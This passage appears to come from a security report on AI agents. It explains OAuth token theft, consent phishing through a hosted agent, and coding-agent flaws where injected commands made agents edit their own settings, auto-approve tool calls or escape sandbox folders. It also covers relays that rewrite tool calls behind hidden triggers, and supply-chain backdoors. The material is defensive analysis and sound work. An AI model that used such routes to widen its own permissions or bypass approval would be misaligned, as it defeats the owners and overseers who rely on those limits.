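
Two separate checks decide whether the bookkeeping assistant makes a payment. The model judges from the text in its context whether the owner wants the payment. The bank's software, which never receives that text, checks whether the assistant's access token allows the payment. The assistant can therefore have more or fewer permissions than it believes.

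| | The assistant believes the owner authorised the action | The assistant doesn't believe this |
|---|---|---|
| The system allows it | The owner asks for a payment to an account on file, and the assistant drafts it. | A line in an invoice asks for the supplier list. The assistant could email the list but declines. |
| The system blocks it | A forged note convinces the assistant that it may now release payments itself. It tries, but its token covers only drafts and the bank rejects the request. | A stranger asks the assistant to release a payment. The assistant declines, and the bank would have rejected the request anyway. |

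An attacker who writes "the owner has approved this" in an email can mislead the assistant, but can't expand the permissions attached to the assistant's token. An attacker who steals the token doesn't need to mislead the assistant, because the bank will accept requests sent directly with the token. Better training might help the assistant reject the false approval, but it can't stop someone from using a stolen token.

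### How an OAuth grant works

The owner doesn't have to give the assistant her email password. Most large online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act in her account with another. A typical grant goes like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the owner to her mail provider's own sign-in page, along with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named right, such as reading mail or sending it.
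2. The provider shows her the name of the app and the scopes. She consents.
3. The provider gives the app an access token for those scopes. The app attaches it to every request, and it usually expires within a few hours.
4. The provider often adds a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The app exchanges it for new access tokens without asking the owner again, so the assistant can still work next Friday.
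5. If the owner or an administrator revokes the grant, the provider stops accepting the refresh token. In some systems an access token that the app already has will keep working until it expires.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows the contents of one obtained from a test account at Microsoft. The visible fields include the user's name, the app's name, the sign-in method and three scopes for reading and changing mail, sending mail, and editing notes. None of these fields shows why a request is being made or who is presenting the token. If the assistant sends a customer a reminder that the owner asked for, and a thief uses the stolen token to send the same customer a false notice of new bank details, the mail service receives the same token both times.

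A thief can exploit an agent's access in two ways. With the assistant's mail token, he can send requests straight to the mail service and do anything the token's scopes allow. These requests bypass the model, so it can't refuse them, but the token works only for that one service. If he instead gets into the owner's account with the software company, he can give the assistant instructions. The harness labels his messages "user", so the assistant follows them as it would the owner's. He can then use every service connected to the assistant and ask about its stored notes, although the model may still decline some requests and the bank still won't let the assistant release payments. Revoking the mail token would stop the thief from using it, but to stop his instructions, the owner would have to end his session.

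### The token that led into Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attacker started with a token that a Vercel employee had granted to an AI product.

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions in the Google Workspace that Vercel uses for email and documents.

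In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers. The intrusion may have begun a month earlier, when password-stealing software infected an employee's computer. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found signs that the employee had been downloading Roblox cheats. Context.ai stopped the intrusion, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens too.

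Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, explains that Google issues these tokens to the app, which stores them on its own servers. A break-in at one small company can therefore expose accounts at many others, and Vercel's bulletin estimates that this one may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Shutting down the servers couldn't cancel tokens the intruder had already copied. OAuth tokens also survive password changes, as Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out.

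According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are named settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often contain passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to prevent anyone from reading it back, and the attacker got only variables without that mark. Trend Micro blames the design for much of the damage, because customers had to turn the protection on for each variable.

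Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later a few more accounts. It confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, and it closed the incident on 16 October. The timing remains in question because a customer said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, and that the key had existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, not a forensic finding.

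In both companies' accounts, the attacker used the token directly, without manipulating a model. Arcade, a company that works on agent security, likewise says that the cause was neither prompt injection nor a bug in a language model. Vercel's chief executive suspected, based on the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel, that AI had helped the attacker work faster, but that would make AI a tool of the attack, not its target. The agents are relevant because they needed wide access to other applications to do their job, though an ordinary program with the same permissions and a token stored in the same way would have created the same risk.

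### Consent phishing through a hosted agent

The Vercel employee meant to connect a genuine product, whereas in consent phishing the attacker tricks someone into granting permissions to an app the attacker controls. The victim signs in on the provider's real page, so the attacker never needs the password.

In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated CoPhish, an attack that used an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Such an agent can have a public page at a genuine Microsoft address, and its builder can choose where the "Login" button leads. In the demonstration, it led to a consent screen for a malicious app. Once the user accepted, the agent received the token and its sign-in routine forwarded a copy to the attacker. Microsoft's servers sent the copy, so the user's network traffic showed no connection to the attacker. The user could then keep chatting with the agent as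 normal.

The agent lured the user and passed the stolen token to the attacker, and the attack didn't depend on the agent's model misinterpreting its input. Microsoft's permission-enforcing software followed a real user's instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the technique and classed it as social engineering.

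A company can reduce the risk by limiting what its staff can consent to. Since July 2025, Microsoft's default policy has stopped ordinary users from granting apps broad access to files and sites. When Datadog published its findings, the policy still let them grant access to mail, chats and calendars to apps registered inside their own company, so an attacker who had one employee's account could target the others. Microsoft had announced a further change for late October that would let them grant access only to notes. Certain administrators, whose tokens would be the most useful to a thief, are exempt from these policies and can approve any such permission for any app, including one from outside the company.

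Monitoring is a weaker safeguard. Datadog recommended watching Microsoft's logs for suspicious changes to agents, but Datadog Security Labs later found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported on were not consistently appearing in the logs.

### When an agent can change its own limits

An injected command can't normally widen an agent's permissions, because separate software enforces them. Flaws in three coding products weakened that separation by letting the model alter something the enforcing software relied on. An attacker who misled the model could therefore also change what the agent could do.

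**GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773).** GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes tests of Copilot's agent in VS Code, a code editor. The agent saved each edit before the user could click "keep" or "undo", so clicking "keep" did nothing. Some settings also took effect as soon as their file changed. In one test, a command planted in a bug report got the agent to change its settings, which started a program of the researcher's choosing before the user could review the edit. Another researcher, Johann Rehberger, found that the agent could turn on automatic approval for its own tool calls.

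Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August 2025 in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, a separate product from VS Code. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Rehberger and two others, and lists no known exploitation. In VS Code, the developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder and prepared a confirmation step for sensitive files such as settings. The confirmation step was needed because the settings file in Rehberger's attack was inside that folder.

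Microsoft later disclosed flaws in both protections. CVE-2025-62449 let an attacker bypass the protection for sensitive files, and Microsoft fixed it in version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension. In August 2026, Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* described CVE-2026-65675, in which malicious content could lead the agent to write outside the project folder if the user had chosen to approve edits automatically. Version 1.132.1 fixed it, and Microsoft again listed the flaw as not exploited.

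**Cursor (CVE-2026-22708).** Cursor is an AI code editor whose users can give its agent an allowlist of commands that it may run without asking. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) explains that some basic commands ran without approval even though they weren't on the list. An agent following injected instructions could use them to change environment variables, and so change how trusted commands behaved. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, gives the example of a developer who approves a routine command for listing versions of a project and unknowingly runs the attacker's code. The approval screen doesn't show the settings that determine what the command does. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, and the public record, dated January 2026, mentions no exploitation.

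**Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532).** OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. The limits should depend on the folder where the user started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead use a folder named in the model's output, even one outside the project. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex program had permission to. The block on network access still worked, which would have made it harder to send stolen data out. OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.39.0 and in 0.4.12 of the code editor extension.

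The Codex fix removed the model's influence over the boundary. VS Code instead prompts a person to confirm requests involving sensitive files, so its protection depends on how well people review them.

### What a person can check before approving

The owner of the small firm releases payments herself. Suppose the assistant tells her that it has verified a supplier's new bank details and that the invoice is ready to pay. She can judge whether she knows the supplier and whether the amount looks right, but for the bank details she has only the assistant's claim. If the assistant relied on a forged record, its summary will repeat the error, as the approval screens did in the data injection attacks that Choi and colleagues tested. To catch the error, she needs information from outside the assistant, such as the account number on the bank's own screen and the old number in her records.

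Programmers often get even less information when they are asked to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval designs and found that the most common type in commercial products shows the raw command on a single line. Designs that give more information, such as a preview of the changes or an outline of the plan, mostly apply to file edits and whole plans. Some prompts give no context, only a choice of whether to allow the action.

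*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approving each action. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user could read the script first, but reading every script would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

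More information doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. They were reviewing finished work, not approving the actions of an agent under attack, but an attacker would also want the result to look normal.

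### Approval fatigue

People may stop paying attention to permission prompts when they see too many, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In Anthropic's data, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. A test of attention has to include dangerous commands and count how many people reject them.

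In a test by Anthropic, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to the software blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but even early in a session, people let through more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem, and the rest may be that dangerous commands are hard to recognise.

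An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent) and missed 116, and its performance didn't decline during a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made this kind of review the default on several Claude Code plans, saying it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. The company was evaluating its own product. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where ambiguous requests led agents to exceed their permissions.

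In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This suggests that past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. A product that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could turn the habit of clicking through into a standing permission. Refusing a request may not stop an agent, since agents typically look for another way to finish the task.

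Some users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than abandoning supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research finding that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when the user is watching and can undo the damage, but it is little help if, for example, the agent has already emailed the firm's supplier list to a stranger.

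Product designers have tried to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's claim that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84 per cent. This works only if the sandbox's limits are correct, and in the affected versions of Codex they weren't. Users can also approve a whole plan at once. They reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because they have more reasons to want a plan changed.

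A user can also set rules in advance. The owner might let the assistant draft payments to accounts on file without asking, but require it to ask about every change of bank details. She would then get few enough questions that she could call the supplier about each one. But a rule set in advance may not suit later events. If a criminal had changed an account on file before she made the rule, the assistant would go on drafting payments to it without asking.

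## Compromised infrastructure between the user and the model

In a prompt injection attack, the software works correctly but delivers hostile content. The mail service records the supplier's real address, the harness puts his email under a tool marker, and the model misclassifies what it reads. An attacker who controls some of that software doesn't need the model to make a mistake. If a tampered harness puts the line about the supplier list under a user marker, even a model that identified roles perfectly would send the list, because the marker falsely indicates that the owner typed the line.

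Costa and colleagues describe an agent loop in which the model uses a history and a set of tools to produce a tool call with arguments, and the tool returns a result. In prompt injection, the attacker can write only to the parts of the history that are open to outsiders. Hostile software can replace the history or the tools before the model reads them, the arguments after the model chooses them, or the result on its way back. For example, the model may choose the right account number, but the software can replace it with the attacker's before the bank receives it. Better training can't prevent this, because the change happens after the model has chosen the number.

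### From the owner to the model and back

After assembling the context for the owner's Friday request, the harness sends it either directly to the company that runs the model or through a model gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers. The model's reply comes back the same way, and any tool call in it goes through a connector to the mail service or the bank.

| Compromised part | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
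|---|---|---|
| Application, including the harness | The whole context and the access tokens it holds | Any message, its role marker, and the limits on tool calls |
| Memory store | Saved notes | The notes that later sessions will use |
| Connector | Requests to its own tools, their results, and any token it holds | Tool descriptions, arguments and results |
| Model gateway | The whole context, including any secrets in it | The request to the model and the model's reply |
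| Model provider | The whole context | The request, the reply and the model itself |
| Tool, such as the mail service | The requests it receives | What it does and what it reports back |

An attacker who has compromised the memory store can write false notes directly instead of tricking the model into writing them, but can affect only what the notes cover. A gateway receives everything the model reads, while a connector that looks up exchange rates should receive only questions about exchange rates.

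The provider has the most control, and studies of gateways usually assume that the provider is honest. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines must instead trust whoever trained or modified the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that models shared on public sites can contain malicious behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

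### Hostile connectors

The developer of a connector writes the descriptions that tell the model what its tools do and when to use them. If the owner installs a connector for exchange rates, its description could falsely state that the tool needs the firm's supplier file to choose the right currency, and the assistant might then send the file with its request. One server's description can also influence how an agent uses tools from other servers, which Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) calls tool shadowing. Although the software is malicious in these cases, the attack still depends on the model's judgement, since a careful model might not send a list of suppliers to get an exchange rate.

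The owner normally approves a connector when she installs it, but an MCP server can change the tools it offers even in the middle of a conversation. A developer could publish an honest description, wait until many people had installed the connector, and then swap in a malicious description. A criminal who took over the developer's account could make the same swap. The harness could catch this by storing a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and asking the owner for approval again if the hash no longer matched. The owner would then have to review harmless revisions as well as malicious ones.

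A hash of the description doesn't cover what the server does, so a remote server could keep the same description and start copying every request it receives. The survey describes a similar problem with shared collections of agent add-ons, where one malicious entry can spread to every agent that automatically installs from the collection. Checking a package's hash doesn't show how the add-on will affect an agent's behaviour.

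A connector can also return false results. Preamble, an AI security company, showed that an attacker who had already compromised a user's machine could feed Claude Desktop false information about what was open in the browser.

A hostile server may attack the connecting software without involving the model. The program mcp-remote lets applications designed for local MCP servers use remote ones. If a remote server requires the user to sign in, it gives mcp-remote the address of the sign-in page to open in a browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-6514, which JFrog rates 9.6 out of 10 for severity. A specially written address could let an attacker run commands of their choice on a Windows computer. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had less control over them.

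This happened during sign-in, before the model could use any of the server's tools. An attacker on the user's local network could also impersonate an honest server if the user connected to it without encryption. The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

### Relays that rewrite tool calls

Companies use model gateways to switch between providers with a single key, or to fall back on a second provider when one fails. Many individuals buy access to models through gateways run by strangers, which researchers call relays or routers. These services are often cheaper than the official ones, accept more forms of payment, or work in countries that a provider doesn't serve.

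Encryption doesn't protect users from the relay itself. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects each connection separately, so the relay decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a new connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) points out that the relay can therefore read the prompts, the tool results and any credentials they contain. The agent can't tell whether the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

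Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested what relays do with this access. They bought access to 28 relays through online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the full paper, explains the method. The researchers connected a coding agent to each relay, gave it realistic programming tasks, and ran every returned tool call in a sandbox. They also let the relays see Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, then watched for anyone using them. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it changed a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package.

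| What the relay did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2 per cent of the relays injected code, and about 4 per cent used the cloud credentials. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites the same study but reports 18 relays that abused credentials, apparently because it also counts the relay that emptied the wallet.

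One relay with a trigger began tampering only after its first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was working on projects in two particular programming languages and could run tool calls without asking for approval. A short test would have detected neither. Liu and colleagues may have missed relays with other triggers, so their counts are a minimum for this sample. The relays came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out private company gateways, so the results don't show how common tampering is elsewhere.

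Traffic sent to an honest relay can also pass through a dishonest one, because relays buy access from each other and the user sees only the first in the chain. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators began sending traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without a person's approval, so a malicious relay could probably have attacked the user's machine with a simple change to a tool call.

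Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found less cause for alarm. They tested 20 paid relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

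Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. They might have added text to the context or just inflated the count, and the user can't tell which. Even 4,200 tokens is enough for several pages of hidden instructions.

The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues sent separate requests and planted no credentials, so they could have missed relays that act only in long sessions or when the traffic contains something worth stealing. Their sample was also small. One of Liu and colleagues' 28 paid relays injected code, and at that rate a random sample of 20 relays would include none that inject code about half the time. But neither sample was random, and Wu and colleagues warn against combining the rates.

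Software on the user's computer can block some altered commands. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allowed only downloads from listed sites and installations of listed packages. On artificial examples, it blocked every altered command and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. According to the commentary, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by putting their code on a listed site. The filter has no copy of the model's original reply to compare with a command, so it can only check whether the command looks acceptable.

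### The unauthorised Cline release

Attackers can also tamper with agent software before anyone installs it. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up an automated workflow in which Claude read and sorted new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, compares this to giving every GitHub user access to that machine's command line.

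The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a bug report could lead to control of Cline's releases:

1. A command in the report's title gets Claude to run the attacker's code.
2. The machine has no right to change Cline's source code, but it shares a cache of stored files with the workflow that builds Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's code replaces some of those files.
3. The nightly workflow loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code again, this time with access to the tokens that Cline uses to publish its software.

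The tokens for test versions could also publish ordinary releases. In *Clinejection*, Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, reports that Claude ran his code every time he tried the injection on a copy of the project. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't address it until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line program. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked them all.

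On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. According to the public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, the version was published at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and Cline marked it as deprecated at 11:30 a.m. StepSecurity, a company that monitors packages for signs of tampering, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000 (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems can download the same package many times.

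The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the agent program that Shapira and colleagues studied. The Cline program was unchanged, so the release didn't give the attacker control of anyone's Cline agent. Rizwan calls OpenClaw harmless, but Likhith considers it dangerous to install without permission because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the machine. Someone who could add this script could also have replaced Cline with a version they controlled.

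The injected workflow probably led to the stolen token, but nobody has proved it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the bug-report workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the workflow but does not show that the thief used it.

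### The LiteLLM backdoor

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that companies can run themselves. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions containing a backdoor, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malicious code searched for passwords, keys and cloud credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its notice, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), adds that the code could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

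Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both versions after they had been available for about 40 minutes. The maintainers and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, according to Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*. Anyone who installed the newest version of LiteLLM, or a program that depended on it, while the two versions were available could have got the backdoor. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it specified exact versions of the packages it used.

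NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports 95 million downloads in a month across all versions of LiteLLM. That averages about 88,000 downloads by people and automated systems every 40 minutes. Some of those would be of older, safe versions, and the maintainers give no count for the two compromised versions.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own software. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier, which may have exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Willison (2026) thought this likely on the day of the attack, and Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, called the Trivy compromise the apparent cause a day later. These were early judgements rather than independent evidence, and the maintainers were still investigating in late March.

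According to the commentary on their paper, Liu and colleagues instead describe the attack as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a stranger's package because it shares a name with a private one. This description fits the evidence less well, because the attacker published new versions of LiteLLM's own public package.

Part of the backdoor was in the gateway's own code, which handles a company's prompts and tool calls. Liu and colleagues treat the incident as an example of tampering with model traffic, but the maintainers describe only the theft of credentials. The incident shows that an attacker could gain the access needed to alter agents' instructions, but it doesn't show that one altered them.

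Companies that run their own gateway also have to keep it updated. In August 2026 LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-84377, which let any logged-in user make the gateway send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. Fixes were already available by then, according to the commentary.

### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature lets the recipient check who signed a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The sender uses a private key sk to compute a signature σ for the message m, and anyone can check it with the matching public key pk:

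σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) → accept or reject

If the signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly that message. The message could still be false, and the signer could have stolen the key.

Software packages can carry a signed record of the source code and automated workflow that produced them. Likhith reports that earlier Cline releases had such records, and that their absence from version 2.3.0 helped StepSecurity flag it within 14 minutes. Rizwan's account suggests that Cline introduced them only in version 2.4.0. Either way, npm accepted the unauthorised release and people installed it, so the records protect only those who check them. Even checking might not have helped if the attacker had published through the nightly workflow, because the package could have carried a genuine record naming Cline's real source code even though the workflow had used altered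 files from the cache.

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies to stop relays from changing tool calls. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client, and the harness would check it before running anything. The researchers knew of no major provider that offered such signatures. Signing would prevent a relay from changing an account number in the model's reply, but not from reading the owner's secrets.

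The signed fields listed in the commentary also omit the request. A relay could therefore alter the owner's request and return the model's answer to the altered version with a valid signature. Including a hash of the request in the signed fields would reveal the change, and Wu and colleagues cite attestation methods that link replies to requests. Tool results need similar protection. Preamble points out that MCP doesn't require servers to sign them, and that a scheme for signing tool descriptions leaves the results unsigned.

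Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS that prevents its operator from reading or changing the traffic. It handles the text inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't inspect or modify. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it. Before sending a request, the user's software checks that this hash matches the program it expects, a process known as remote attestation. The guarantee against tampering is that

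Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≈ 0

where b is the request the user sends, b′ is the one the provider receives, r is the provider's reply, and r′ is the reply the user's software accepts. The operator can still block a request, but has almost no chance of passing off an altered one as successful. In tests, altered commands, swapped packages, hidden triggers and copied secrets all worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. The relay added about six milliseconds to each request.

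Xie and colleagues stress that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so someone still has to read the program and confirm that it does what it should. They kept the trusted part to 851 lines, which makes this easier. When they asked two coding agents to find ten planted violations, one found all ten and the other found eight, so an audit can miss problems even in a small program. AEGIS also relies on sound hardware and an honest provider, and it doesn't hide the length or timing of messages.

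An invoice with a hidden command would pass all these checks. The supplier really sent it, and an honest relay would deliver it to the model unaltered. If the model then produced a tool call to send him the supplier list, the provider would sign that call too.

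## Why one agent's reach multiplies the damage

An attacker who takes control of an agent can do only what the agent can do. If the bookkeeping assistant could only read invoices, a command hidden in one of them would achieve little. But the owner has connected it to her mail, files and bank to save herself time, and an attacker can use each of those connections too. An agent's reach is the systems, data and people it can affect, and the actions it can take, with the permissions it holds.

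### The parts of reach

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for what one mistake or compromise can affect before a further step needs new authorisation. By this measure, a warning in the system prompt doesn't reduce an agent's reach at all, because its access tokens, file permissions and network connections stay the same. Reach has six parts:

| Part of reach | In the bookkeeping case |
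|---|---|
| Systems connected | Mail, shared files, the supplier file and the bank |
| Rights in each | The assistant can read and send mail, but can only draft payments |
| People served | One owner, though its messages go to every supplier and customer |
| Speed | Up to hundreds of tool calls in a single turn |
| Time between human checks | The owner sees each payment before releasing it, but rarely looks at sent mail |
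| Persistence | Saved notes and long-lasting tokens outlive the conversation |

An agent's speed matters mainly in combination with the time between checks. If an agent makes r calls a minute and a person looks at its work every t minutes, it can make r × t calls before anyone can notice a problem. At 12 calls a minute, that is 120 calls if the person checks every ten minutes, or 5,760 if they check every eight hours.

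The number of people an agent serves can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said that company agents usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. One, who works in health care, said that if a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent can access those records.

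How long an attack lasts depends on where the attacker's change is stored. Dehghantanha distinguishes attacks that last for one session from those that survive in a memory store, an access token or a software update channel. A change can persist even after the agent notices it. In a test from *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule telling it to recommend a particular credit card, refused to follow it and warned the user. But it left the user to delete the rule, so the rule stayed in place for later sessions.

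### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put a command in the untrusted content that makes the agent send the private data out. An agent that lacks any one of the three can't be used for this kind of theft. In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three. It couldn't send messages, but loading an image was enough to send data out.

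Willison considers the ways to leak data almost limitless, since any tool that requests a web page or offers the user a link might carry data out. Companies had promptly fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That can work for a finished product, but users who combine connectors from different developers can recreate the trifecta, and no single developer can prevent it. Sometimes one connector is enough to create it. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could propose code changes in a way that exposed the private code to outsiders.

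The trifecta describes data theft, so it misses some other attacks. A supplier who wants a bank account number changed needs only untrusted content and an assistant with the right to change it. The "Rule of Two", a later guideline, covers such changes. The trifecta also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, which depends partly on how well the model resists injected commands. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and Willison has little faith in the model's resistance or in filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

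### Counting the paths

Suppose the owner gives the assistant more work. It now reads six sources: mail, shared files, the supplier file, the bank's list of payments, her calendar and web pages. It writes to four channels: email, draft payments, a folder shared with customers, and online forms. Text from any source could influence what the assistant writes to any channel, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 paths.

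Now suppose she replaces it with four agents, each with one channel, and divides the six sources among them. If agent i has sᵢ sources and cᵢ channels, the number of paths is

s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + s₄c₄ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 6

because every cᵢ is 1. The total is six however she divides the sources, as long as each goes to only one agent. A command hidden in an email could previously have used any of the four channels, but now it can use only one.

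The count assumes the agents don't communicate. If all four can message each other, text from any source can again influence any channel, and the other 18 paths return. An attack along one of those paths has to get through at least two agents, which gives the defender another chance to stop it.

Real tasks are also hard to divide this cleanly. The agent that drafts payments needs the invoice from the mail, the account number from the supplier file and the bank's list of earlier payments. If the owner gives several agents the same source, the number of paths rises, and if all four read everything, it returns to 24. She could restrict each agent more tightly, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of how overly narrow permissions left its own agents making decisions with incomplete information.

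Some paths are also more dangerous than others. A path from strangers' emails to draft payments matters more than one from the bank's list to the customer folder. Email contains both private data and text from outsiders, so an agent that can read and send it has the whole lethal trifecta, but this counts as only one path.

Agents that look separate may also be connected without their owner knowing. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two separate environments with a common tool for testing coding agents. The tool's default settings put both on the same network, and the researchers could pass new information from one to the other.

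*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a more general result about dividing work. If p₀ is the original principal and each pᵢ gets its permissions from the one before it, then

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

where BR is the set of resources that an agent can affect within its permissions and a fixed risk budget. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain is limited to that agent's share. This requires software that enforces the limits at every step. The result also covers only what each agent can do directly. If the mail agent falsely reports that a supplier's new account is genuine, a payment agent that believes the report will use its own permissions to draft the payment.

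### Comparing an agent with a compromised employee

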